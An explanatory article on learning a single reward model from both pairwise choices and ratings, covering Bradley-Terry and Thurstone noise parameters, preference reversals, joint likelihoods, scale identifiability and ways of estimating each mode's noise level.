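# Learning a reward from choices and ratings together, with a separate noise level for each

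## What are choices, ratings and reversals, and what does a noise parameter describe?

A reward model is a function, now usually a neural network, that assigns an item a number, called the reward, to represent how good a person finds it. Economists call much the same quantity utility. The item may be a chatbot's answer, a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement or a compressed video. Developers fit the model to human judgments. A person can pick the better of two items, which is a comparison or choice, or grade one item on a fixed scale, which is a rating. Each way of asking is a feedback mode. Choices and ratings both carry information about what people like, so developers can train one reward model on both at once. People may answer one kind of question more reliably than the other, so developers can give each mode its own noise parameter.

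### Why developers learn a reward from people

A programmer can write down the reward for some tasks, such as a video game that already has a score, but for many others nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A hand-written formula would capture the goal only approximately, and a robot could maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. People can still recognise a clean table, so the researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the answers while a software agent learned to maximise the reward it currently predicted. A contractor needed three to five seconds for an average question, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot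 a backflip.

The same recipe later became standard for language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. Developers now combine this with other methods. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can serve as the reward, so learned rewards matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". Optimisation favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes, so it matters whether the reward model was inferred correctly from the human data.

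### Choices and the rationality coefficient β

Most reward models trained on comparisons rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write u_A and u_B for the rewards of items A and B. Then

P(A chosen over B) = s(β(u_A − u_B)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function s is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices depend on differences in reward. Suppose A's reward is exactly 1 higher than B's.

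- At β = 0 the probability of choosing A is s(0) = 0.50, a coin toss.
- At β = 1 it is s(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73.
- At β = 3 it is s(3) = 1/(1 + 0.050) ≈ 0.95.

As β grows without limit, the person always picks the better item. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that much earlier work either left β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, or used the same β for every kind of feedback. They doubt that this is safe, because demonstrating a task, for example, can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it.

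Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the logistic formula by assuming that a person perceives each item's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the item with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. A standard Gumbel disturbance gives β = 1 and one twice as wide gives β = 0.5, so β is the inverse of a noise level.

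The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. The formula also multiplies β by the reward gap, so a gap of 1 at β = 3 gives the same probability, 95%, as a gap of 3 at β = 1. A value of β is therefore meaningful only once the unit of reward is fixed.

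β also doesn't cover every kind of mistake. Under the formula, errors become very rare when the gap is large. At β = 1 and a gap of 10, a person picks the worse item about once in 22,000 tries. But real contractors misclick and lose attention even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the probability of a wrong answer from falling below 5%.

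*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes L. L. Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry with normally distributed noise. The model's single noise parameter covers both differences between observers and changes in one observer's opinion from one occasion to the next. Combining the two can mislead. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. With a reward gap of 1, β = 1 fits the pooled data almost perfectly, even though no annotator had any doubt.

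### Ratings and the rating noise σ

The simplest model of a rating is a sum:

rating = reward + offset + random error.

The offset is a constant for each rater, positive for a generous grader and negative for a harsh one. The random error differs from one rating to the next, averages zero, and has standard deviation σ, the rating noise. If an answer's reward is 6 on a ten-point scale, the rater's offset is +1 and σ is 1, the ratings average 7 and about two thirds of them fall between 6 and 8. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which describes a dataset for judging the quality of compressed video, uses this model with a separate offset for each viewer, alongside a Bradley-Terry model for comparisons. The rating model is an idealisation, because real scales have a top and a bottom and most allow only whole numbers.

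Averaging reduces the random error but not the offset. The mean of n independent ratings has a standard error of σ/√n, so with σ = 1 the error is 0.5 after four ratings and 0.1 after a hundred. The mean in the example still settles at 7 instead of 6. The offset doesn't affect rankings if the same rater grades every item, because adding a constant to every grade cannot change their order. Random error can change the order. When a rater with σ = 1 grades two items whose rewards differ by 1, the better item gets the higher grade about 76% of the time, close to what a chooser with β = 1 achieves. At σ = 3 this falls to about 59%.

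People's accuracy differs between the two modes. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks, randomly assigning each worker to a version that asked for either numbers or comparisons. They then turned the numbers into orderings and counted the errors. Workers who compared circles by area got 6% of the pairs wrong, against 18% for those who estimated the areas. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for comparisons and 46% for estimates, with the estimates barely better than guessing. For advertising taglines, they were 29% and 31%. Comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks.

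That is a good reason to give the two modes different noise levels, but it is weaker evidence about what kind of error the numbers contain. Five of the tasks had a true answer, and any departure from it counted as an error, whether it was one worker's slip or a misperception everybody shared. The taglines and a task on the relevance of search results had no true answer, so the researchers counted how often workers contradicted one another. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. If they are right, the modes differ in more than the amount of noise.

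### The two bets

Psychologists had found a case of this decades earlier. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offers a 99% chance to win 4 dollars and a 1% chance to lose 1 dollar, for an average payoff of 3.95 dollars. The long shot offers a 33% chance to win 16 dollars and a 67% chance to lose 2 dollars, for an average payoff of 3.94 dollars.

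In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Students also rated how strongly they preferred the safe bet they had picked on a four-point scale. The average was 3.10 where they later reversed and 3.06 where they did not, so indifference does not explain the pattern.

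In a preference reversal, a person chooses A over B but gives B the higher price or rating. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed this to how people set prices. A seller starts from the amount the bet could win, such as 16 dollars for a long shot, and lowers it for the poor odds, but not enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight.

The classic evidence on reversals compares choices with prices rather than ratings. It still bears on reward models because a price, like a rating, is a number that a person attaches to one item at a time. However, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew on their own earlier work, in which ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the payoffs. A conflict between choices and prices therefore doesn't guarantee one between choices and ratings,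 but it does show that two kinds of feedback can disagree about the same items in a consistent direction.

### Error that averages out, and error that does not

Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of their interview with a student from a later experiment, which used a roulette wheel and points convertible to money. He answered every question three times. Each time, he chose a safe bet (35 chances in 36 to win 400 points) over a long shot (11 in 36 to win 1,600), but he priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

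The long shot's price varies by about 75 points around its average. This variation is random error, so more repetitions would give a more precise average. But the average is near 567, well above the 400 that the safe bet could pay at most, and the participant still chose the safe bet all three times. More repetitions would only make this contradiction more certain. The experimenter showed him that she could take 149 points from him in each round by trading on his own stated prices, and he granted that the pattern did not fit together. He still said he would be happier playing the safe bet. He also said he could not bid more than 400 for it, since that was all it could pay, so the ceiling of the price scale may have contributed to the contradiction.

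Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, ran the same test on 184 people. Each person chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, with other questions in between, and valued each bet four times. Using each person's majority choice and median valuation, Loomes and Pogrebna counted 117 reversals of the classic kind and one of the opposite kind. Random variation around perfectly consistent preferences can also make one kind of inconsistency more common than the other, as they show with a constructed example, so this imbalance is not decisive by itself. The repeated choices are harder to explain by random variation. Of the 117 people, 102 chose the safer bet all eight times, which an indifferent person would do with probability 1/256, and 85 of them valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the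 safer bet could pay.

The valuations were noisy as well. The four values each person gave for the long shot had an average standard deviation of about £4.30, against £0.88 for the safe bet. A noise parameter describes that spread, but not the gap between choices and valuations. Loomes and Pogrebna also used repeated choices between the long shot and various sums of money to work out what the bet was worth to each person. The average was £6.55, while the average direct valuation was £18.32, and 94% of participants valued the bet above what their choices implied. Independent random errors would have made some valuations too high and others too low.

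A difference between modes that persists however many answers one collects is a systematic disagreement. Neither β nor σ can represent it, because both describe scatter around one common reward. The rater's offset cannot represent it either, because the offset shifts all items equally, whereas a reversal changes their order. The model needs a mode-specific bias, a term that favours certain items under one way of asking, whatever their reward. Economists have also tried to explain reversals with more elaborate models of error alone.

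A joint model, in which one reward generates both the choices and the ratings, still produces an answer when the two conflict. With no other term to explain the contradictions, the fit can treat them as random error by lowering β or raising σ. Pukdee and colleagues prove something similar for comparisons alone. If no set of scores can reproduce people's choices, Bradley-Terry training still returns the scores that come closest, so obtaining a fitted reward is no evidence that the model is right. But Ghosal and colleagues report that fitting β to data improves the learned reward even when people's errors are systematic, which suggests that a wrong description of the errors may still be useful. This leaves open whether separate noise levels for choices and ratings fairly describe a conflict between them or hide it.

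## How can one reward be learned from choices and ratings together?

### The joint likelihood

To fit one reward to both kinds of answers, a developer needs a formula that takes candidate rewards and noise levels and gives the probability of the answers people actually gave. This probability is the likelihood, and the usual way to fit a model is to search for the values that make it largest. If the random errors in different answers are independent, the probabilities of the answers multiply and their logarithms add. With the logistic formula for comparisons and normally distributed errors for ratings, the joint log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

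Σ log s(β(u_chosen − u_rejected)) + Σ [−(x − u − b)²/(2σ²) − log σ].

The first sum runs over the comparisons and the second over the ratings. x is a rating, u is the reward of the item that received it, and b is the offset. The model is joint because the same rewards appear in both sums.

A comparison's term is close to zero when the chosen item has a much higher reward than the rejected one, and strongly negative when it has a much lower one. A rating's term decreases with the square of the distance between the rating and its predicted value, u + b. The −log σ term penalizes large σ. Without it, the fit could make the penalty for any rating error arbitrarily small by raising σ.

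Suppose a rater gives A an 8 and B a 6 and also picks A over B, and let b, β and σ all equal 1. The ratings alone would put the rewards at 7 and 5. Including the choice moves them slightly further apart, to about 7.1 and 4.9, because a larger gap makes the choice of A more probable. The change is small because a gap of 2 already gives that choice a probability of 88%.

A comparison pushes two rewards apart with a force of β times the predicted probability of the opposite answer, so the force never exceeds β. A rating pulls on its item's reward with a force of (x − u − b)/σ², which has no upper limit. If σ = 1 and a rater types 1 instead of 9, it takes more than eight comparisons at β = 1 to keep the reward at the value that matches a 9.

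### The unit and the zero of the reward

The joint model, too, needs a unit of reward before β means anything. In the formula above, the unit is one point on the rating scale. That is a convention, which becomes visible if the rating formula has a slope a:

rating = a·u + b + random error.

Multiplying every reward by some number c and dividing both β and a by c doesn't change the model's predictions. For example, with c = 10, a gap of 2 with β = 1 and a = 1 becomes a gap of 20 with β = 0.1 and a = 0.1. Both versions predict that people choose the better item 88% of the time and rate it 2 points higher, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of data.

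The analyst therefore has to fix one quantity. Setting a = 1 makes the rating point the unit, while setting β = 1 ties the unit to the noise in choices. The analyst can also fix how widely rewards spread across items. With enough overlapping answers, the rest can then be estimated from the data. Transport economists similarly fix the scale in one dataset and estimate it in another. Fixing two of these quantities at once adds an assumption about how people answer, which may be wrong. For example, a = 1 and β = 1 together imply that people choose an item 73% of the time when its reward is one rating point higher than the alternative's.

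If σ is in reward units, the same rescaling multiplies it by c, so βσ stays the same. This product therefore measures how noisy ratings are relative to choices, regardless of the reward unit.

The analyst must also choose where the reward's zero lies. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they are not enough to tell whether any item is good. Ratings are absolute numbers, but the offset b connects the reward's zero to the rating scale, so adding 5 to every reward and subtracting 5 from b changes no prediction. The analyst therefore sets one item's reward, or the average reward, to zero.

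When several people rate items, the model needs a separate offset for each rater. Suppose A and B both have a reward of 6, but a generous rater (offset +1) grades A and a harsh one (offset −1) grades B. Apart from random error, the ratings are 7 and 5, so a model with one shared offset would learn from them that A's reward is 2 higher than B's. With separate offsets, the ratings alone can't show whether the gap comes from the raters or the items. Comparisons between A and B can, because people would choose each about half the time if the rewards are equal.

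When raters can only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a threshold replaces the offset. The threshold is the reward at which an item is equally likely to get either answer.

### Noise levels as weights

How much a rating should count relative to a comparison depends on how much information each gives about the difference in reward between A and B. For a simple estimate, information is the inverse of the variance. One rating of each item, from the same rater, gives an estimate of the difference with variance 2σ², so the pair of ratings gives information 1/(2σ²). One comparison gives β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. This is largest at a tie, where p = 1/2 and the information is β²/4.

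At β = σ = 1, the information from a pair of ratings is 0.5 and from a comparison is 0.25, so a pair of ratings is as informative as two comparisons, or one comparison per rating. If σ doubles, the pair's information falls to 0.125, and one comparison is as informative as two pairs of ratings.

The balance also depends on the size of the gap, because people choose correctly almost every time when one item is much better, and an answer that was nearly certain adds little. For β = σ = 1:

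| Gap in reward | Information from one comparison | Comparisons that equal one pair of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 11 |

Ratings stay informative however large the reward gap between two items only because the normal model assumes an unbounded rating scale. On a real ten-point scale, excellent items cluster at 9 and 10, so the ratings no longer separate them.

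### The noise level hidden in a loss weight

A developer can also train on both kinds of data without writing down any noise level, by adding a squared-error loss for ratings to the usual loss for comparisons:

loss = −Σ log s(u_chosen − u_rejected) + λ Σ (x − u − b)².

Choosing the weight λ on the squared error amounts to assuming a noise level σ for the ratings. The squared error has the coefficient 1/(2σ²) in the negative log-likelihood, so a weight of λ implies σ² = 1/(2λ). A weight of 1 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.7, and a weight of 0.01 to σ ≈ 7. On a ten-point scale, a σ of 7 would mean that a single rating gives almost no information.

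If the training code averages each loss over its own data instead of summing, the implied σ also depends on the sizes of the datasets. With 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 ratings and λ = 1, each rating gets the same weight as in a summed loss with λ = 10, which implies σ ≈ 0.22. Collecting 9,000 more ratings would raise the implied σ to about 0.7, even if the new ratings were no noisier than the old ones.

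This loss also contains no β, which amounts to setting β = 1. If the ratings are on a 100-point scale and the developer doesn't rescale them, the model predicts that people choose the better of two items ten points apart 99.995% of the time. Weighting the comparison loss doesn't fix this. A weight of 2 counts every comparison twice, but it doesn't change the predicted probability for a given gap the way β would.

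The developer also cannot find λ by minimising the training loss. The loss lacks the −log σ term, so it is always smallest at λ = 0, where the ratings have no effect. The developer has to choose λ by some other test, such as accuracy on answers held back from training, or estimate σ directly.

### Ratings in reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for almost any kind of human feedback to a robot. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A second ingredient, the grounding ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, because only behaviour has a reward. The probability of an option then grows exponentially with its reward:

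P(c) = exp(β·u(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·u(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over all options c′ in C.

In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A demonstration is a choice from all the behaviours the person could have demonstrated. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the answers, with a separate β for each, assuming the answers are independent given the reward.

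Jeon and colleagues work out ten kinds of feedback, none of which is a grade on a scale. The closest is reward and punishment, in which a person gives the robot +1 or −1. The paper cites evidence that people reward and punish according to how well the robot does compared with what they expected. It therefore treats the rating as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, where +1 means choosing the first and −1 means choosing the second.

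A grade of 7 out of 10 is harder to fit into the formula, because the options are now ten numbers and each would have to stand for some behaviour. If 10 stands for excellent behaviour and 1 for terrible behaviour, the formula predicts that people mostly answer 10, whatever they have just seen, because 10 has the highest reward. The formula gives a sensible result if the person gains from accuracy instead, with a payoff of −(x − u − b)² for the grade x. The probability of each grade is then proportional to exp(−β(x − u − b)²), a normal curve restricted to whole numbers, with σ² = 1/(2β). But the formula was based on the idea that people choose the option with the highest reward, and a rater who maximises accuracy no longer does that. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the formula won't cover every kind of feedback.

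The noise levels are free parameters in their combined formula, and the main text gives no method for finding them. In their case study, they combined a hand-written reward, a corrected trajectory and a comparison, treating each answer as a strict constraint on the reward. This is the limit as β goes to infinity, where nobody makes mistakes.

### A noise ratio fitted for each dataset

A joint model is useful in image quality research because some datasets contain ratings and others comparisons, and an image that gets a 4 in one experiment may get a 2 in another. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) puts both kinds of data on one scale. It uses Thurstone's model for the comparisons and fixes the noise so that a gap of one unit means that 75% of people prefer the better image, which corresponds to β ≈ 1.1 in the logistic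 model. It converts a rating x to the same scale as a·x + b and gives the converted rating a standard deviation of a·c·σ, where σ is the fixed noise of the comparisons.

The analyst sets σ by convention, and the fit estimates a, b and c along with the quality of every image. Each dataset gets its own a, b and c, because raters in different experiments use the scale differently and may be more or less consistent. The published code, gfxdisp's *pwcmp_rating_unified*, returns these three numbers for each dataset. Its worked example includes one image with comparisons but no ratings, and another with no comparisons, which the model can still place because people rated it.

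Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues interpret c as the noise of ratings relative to comparisons. A value of 1.5 means that ratings have a 50% larger standard deviation than comparisons, and they recommend ratings when c is below 1 and comparisons when it is above. This interpretation holds if c is measured on the common scale. In their formula, however, the ratio of the two noises on that scale is a·c, so c depends on the units of the ratings. Dividing all ratings by ten would divide c by ten without any change in how people judge. Taken literally, their value of 1.24 for a dataset with ratings from 0 to 100 would mean that ratings of one image scatter by only about 1.3 points, which is implausibly little. The software presumably measures c on the common scale.

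The fitted value of c varies a good deal, so a noise ratio from one task is a poor guide to another. It was 1.5 for 60 compressed videos and 1.24 for the image collection TID2013, but 0.8 for another image collection, LIVE, where the ratings were less noisy than the choices. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also refitted four of the datasets that Shah and colleagues had collected. They found c = 1.74 for judging the pitch of piano notes, but 0.91 for distances between cities, 0.81 for counting spelling mistakes and 0.76 for guessing ages. The three values below 1 are surprising, because Shah and colleagues had found more errors in the numbers than in the comparisons for every task. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that c also reflects how many measurements each mode has, which may explain part of the difference.

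Combining ratings and comparisons often helped, but not always. For city distances, the average error of the joint estimates was 0.19, against 0.26 for ratings alone and 0.30 for comparisons alone. For spelling mistakes, the joint estimates were worse than ratings alone (0.89 against 0.79), and for piano notes they were slightly worse than comparisons alone (0.33 against 0.32). In simulations with the noise ratio set to 0.5, 1, 1.24 and 2, the less noisy mode did best for the same time spent, and a mixture was a reasonable compromise when it was unknown which mode was less noisy.

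The model assumes that ratings are linearly related to the quality implied by comparisons. The researchers found correlations of 0.98 for the videos and 0.90 in magnitude for TID2013. For a few images at the low-quality end of the TID2013 scale, though, comparisons implied worse quality than the ratings did. They judged this too little evidence to justify a curve, so the linear model treats such differences as noise.

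### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, take up the idea of an imagined alternative and apply it to ratings of any kind. In their model, SCoRa (short for Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), a rating is a comparison between the item and a fictitious item whose reward is θ₀. The same kind of formula covers both modes:

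- for a comparison with answer r, P(r) is proportional to f(r)·exp(r(u_A − u_B));
- for a rating t, P(t) is proportional to g(t)·exp(t(u_A − θ₀)).

An answer can be +1 or −1, or a number for how much better A is. The functions f and g, which the researchers call root laws, describe how answers are distributed when the two sides are equal. If f gives +1 and −1 equal probability, the comparison formula becomes the logistic one with β = 2. If g is a normal distribution with variance v, ratings are normal with mean v(u_A − θ₀) and variance v. A rating divided by v is then u_A − θ₀ plus an error with standard deviation 1/√v, so v = 4 corresponds to σ = 0.5 in reward units.

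The root laws therefore contain the noise levels, so the analyst sets these in advance by choosing the root laws. The fit then learns the rewards and the threshold. Fageot and colleagues note that their family of models roughly includes that of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with a normal root law for ratings and a coin-flip root law for comparisons. But Fageot and colleagues' family has no counterpart to the fitted c.

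The method starts from a prior, an assumed normal distribution of plausible values for the rewards and the threshold, and finds the most probable values given the data. There is provably always exactly one such solution. The proof relies on fixed root laws and wouldn't carry over directly to a free β, which multiplies the rewards. Raising one rating of an item also provably never lowers its estimated reward relative to the threshold, and a new rating raises it exactly when the rating is higher than the model predicted.

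Another theorem limits how far a single answer can move the estimates, in proportion to the largest answer the scale allows. When ratings must lie between −1 and 1, the limit protects against a careless or malicious rater. Normally distributed ratings have no largest value, so the limit is infinite, which is also why the mistyped rating in the earlier example had such a large effect.

Fageot and colleagues then used simulated answers about 100 items to test how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. When both modes cost the same and the pairs were random, mixing them brought no benefit. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split all recovered the true scores at about the same rate, though comparisons did slightly better. The results hardly changed when the researchers generated answers from a uniform root law and fitted a normal one. This tested the effect of assuming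 the wrong shape of error, but the simulated errors were still random in both modes.

They next looked for conditions that would favour a mixture. They made a comparison use three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, drew the true scores from a distribution with a few extreme values, and counted errors on the best items far more heavily than errors on the rest. They collected ratings first and used the resulting estimates to focus the comparisons on promising items. Under these conditions, the mixture did better than either mode alone. In one experiment, where the items fell into five known groups, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either mode alone to more than 0.9 with the mixture. Any split that gave each mode at least 10% of the budget did about equally well.

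Suppose raters give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and β = 1 for both choices and ratings. Two excellent items that both lie about 3 units above the threshold each get a thumbs-up about 95% of the time, so another thumbs-up reveals little about either of them. By the information formula, one direct comparison of the two gives about as much information about the gap between their rewards as 11 thumbs ratings of each item.

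It is less clear how far this carries over to practice. The budget in the experiment with five groups would cover 1,000 ratings of every item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several independent ratings of the same item from one user is unrealistic. The assumed costs of comparisons and ratings are also doubtful. Comparisons took less time than ratings in all seven of Shah and colleagues' tasks, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured 3.4 seconds for an image comparison and 7.7 seconds for a rating. Comparing two long texts or videos may well take longer than rating one, but the advantage of mixing comparisons and ratings depends partly on that difference.

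### Separate accuracies that the analyst supplies

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study the related problem of picking the best few from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a limited number of human judgments. The judgments are comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A person prefers A to B with probability Φ(β₁(u_A − u_B)) and gives A a thumbs-up with probability Φ(β₀(u_A − θ₀)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Goldberger and Rudi justify using separate accuracies, β₁ and β₀, by citing Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who found that one underlying quality can fit both kinds of data if the noise may differ.

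The scale problem arises here too, and they settle it by fixing the spread of rewards across items. The analyst can then work out the remaining parameters from three quantities that are easier to judge:

- how often a comparison of two random items comes out right;
- how often a thumb for a random item is right;
- what share of items gets a thumbs-up.

For example, if rewards have a variance of 1 and β₁ = 0.5, a comparison of two random items agrees with their true order 70% of the time.

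In this model, an accuracy cannot exceed 1. With a variance of 1, people can therefore get at most 80% of comparisons right, so an analyst who believes they get 90% right has to choose a variance of at least 4.7.

The selection procedure treats the accuracies as known and doesn't update them as answers arrive. The model gives all evaluators the same values and treats any differences in their accuracy or strictness as noise. For ratings, the noise also includes uncertainty about where the threshold lies. A low β₀ can therefore mean that people judge single items badly, or that they judge them well but disagree about what deserves a thumbs-up.

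Goldberger and Rudi explain how answers about some items change the estimates for others. Suppose people prefer A to B, C to D, and then B to C. The last answer raises the estimates for B and for A, which beat B, and lowers the estimates for C and D. The rewards are now linked, so a later thumbs-up for B also changes the estimates for the other three. Ratings alone would not create such links between items whose rewards were independent at the start.

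Their procedure at first chose whichever judgment most reduced the uncertainty about the rewards, which they describe as a mistake because it gave ratings an unfair advantage. A rating helps establish how good the items are on average, which a comparison cannot do, but the average doesn't affect which items are best. Their corrected criterion ignores the average. In simulations, the procedure used ratings and comparisons in ways they found intuitive and did substantially better than existing methods.

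### Mixed likelihoods in a Gaussian process

The models so far either give each item its own score or compute the score from known features. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process to learn a reward that varies smoothly with an item's properties, such as the settings that control a robot's walk. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it gives an estimate and an uncertainty for items nobody has judged. Wu and colleagues assume that one function generates all the data and that the answers are independent given that function, so they can add up one log-likelihood for each type of data, as in the joint formula above. The exact calculation is intractable for data such as choices, so they maximise a lower bound on the likelihood.

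In one application, people looked for distortions in a virtual-reality display. The researchers knew in advance that people can only guess when there is no distortion, and they entered this knowledge as artificial measurements with normally distributed noise, which they set by hand. With a very small variance of 0.0001, the model used most of its capacity to match the artificial measurements and adapted slowly to real answers. Setting σ too low for one kind of data therefore gives that data too much weight in the fit.

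Wu and colleagues use a different kind of human rating from the other models. People first choose between two items and then rate how confident they are, so the rating describes the size of the gap in reward between the two, not the reward of a single item. The model divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each confidence level, and learns the boundaries from the data. A confidence level is most probable when the gap lies in its interval and becomes less probable as the gap moves away from it. The rate of this decrease is fixed, as is the noise in the choices. The learned boundaries adapt to how a person uses the confidence scale, but the model has no free parameter for how erratically they use it, apart from an allowance for occasional random answers.

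The assumption of independent errors is doubtful here. Someone who misperceives a surface as rough will probably choose it as the rougher one and also feel sure of that choice, so the model counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

The confidence ratings still helped in a study of touch, in which five people each compared 50 pairs of printed surfaces for roughness and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. For four of the five, the model trained on choices and confidence predicted held-back choices better than the model trained on choices alone. The fifth person gave the highest rating 48% of the time, which left the model little data for learning the boundaries between ratings. The joint model also did better in a second test, on how natural a four-legged robot's walk looks, but all 472 answers came from one of the researchers.

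## How are the noise levels estimated, and what does estimating them gain?

Several of the models above need β or σ as an input. A developer can estimate these noise levels by telling people which reward to pursue and seeing how well they pursue it, by asking people the same question more than once, or by fitting them together with the unknown reward.

### Calibration on a known reward

Calibration estimates β from questions where the reward is already known. Ghosal and colleagues showed people a grid of coloured tiles with a list of what each colour was worth, and people gave feedback as if those values were their own. The estimate of β is the value that makes their answers most probable. If A is worth 1 more than B and a person picks A in 73 of 100 such questions, the estimate is ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

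The same procedure would work for ratings. The average difference between the ratings and the known rewards gives the offset, and the spread of the differences gives σ. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person picks the point where a robot's planned movement should end, but not ratings.

Calibration assumes that people make the same errors with a reward they are given as with their own. This is plausible for steering a robot, where many errors come from the controls, but less plausible for ratings. A rater who knows what each tile is worth can add up the points, so calibration would mostly measure arithmetic mistakes, which don't arise when someone grades a chatbot's tone. The two rewards must also be on the same scale, which Ghosal and colleagues ensured by scaling every reward function so that the squares of its four colour values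 add up to 1.

Calibration also takes a fair number of answers. People guess when the gap in reward is tiny and almost never err when it is huge, so neither kind of comparison gives much information about β. The most informative gap is one where people err about 8% of the time. Even if every pair has that gap, the standard error after 20 comparisons is about a third of β.

### Repeated answers

Repeated ratings make it possible to estimate σ without knowing the reward. If a rater grades the same item twice, the reward and the offset are the same both times, so the difference between the two grades has variance 2σ². If such differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, σ is about 1 point.

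Repeated comparisons are less useful. A person who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 61% for p = 0.73. The analyst can use the rate of agreement to calculate p, and then β times the reward gap, but not β alone. Xing (2026) notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a weak preference can therefore be mistaken for near-indifference when the items were hard to evaluate. In a case study of perceptual comparisons, response times and gaze contained information about the gap that the choices did not.

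This way of estimating noise assumes that the repeated answers are independent and that the person's taste stays the same. If a rater remembers giving a 7 and types 7 again, the estimate of σ will be too small. If the repeats come from different people, σ also includes their differences in taste. The estimate also misses any error that a person makes every time. For example, the student who priced the safe bet at 400 points three times in a row would get σ = 0 for that bet, even though he chose it each time over a long shot that he priced higher.

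Rating noise can be estimated from similar items instead of identical ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares ratings from people with those of a simulated teacher, who gives similar ratings to attempts at a task with similar total rewards. People often rated such attempts differently. Some of this variation may reflect things people cared about that the task's official reward leaves out, rather than noise. A reward function trained on the human ratings still did only slightly worse than one trained on the simulated ratings.

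### Fitting the noise together with the reward

Developers learn a reward from people because nobody can write it down, which also makes calibration impractical. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this and mention fitting β instead to answers about an unknown reward, by averaging over all the rewards the person might have, but they didn't test this.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that the noise parameter β cannot be identified without a calibration reward. This is true for comparisons alone, but in a joint model the ratings can set the scale of the reward, provided that choices and ratings reflect the same underlying reward.

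Fitting the rewards and noise levels jointly can also underestimate the noise. If every item has its own free reward and only one rating, the fit can set each reward to match its rating exactly. With no errors left, the −log σ term grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero, so the model with the highest likelihood has perfect ratings, whatever the comparisons show. With two ratings per item and few comparisons, σ no longer shrinks to zero, but the estimate of σ² is about half the true value because each reward adapts to its own two ratings. Averaging over the possible rewards instead of picking the best-fitting ones avoids this. Similarly, rewards that adapt to chance results in the comparisons make choices look more consistent than they are, so the estimate of β is too high.

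More fundamentally, Xing argues that comparison data collected without designing the questions cannot in general separate reward from attention and from people's default tendencies. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, Xing also finds a cyclic pattern that exceeds sampling noise and that no single reward can represent, whatever the value of β.

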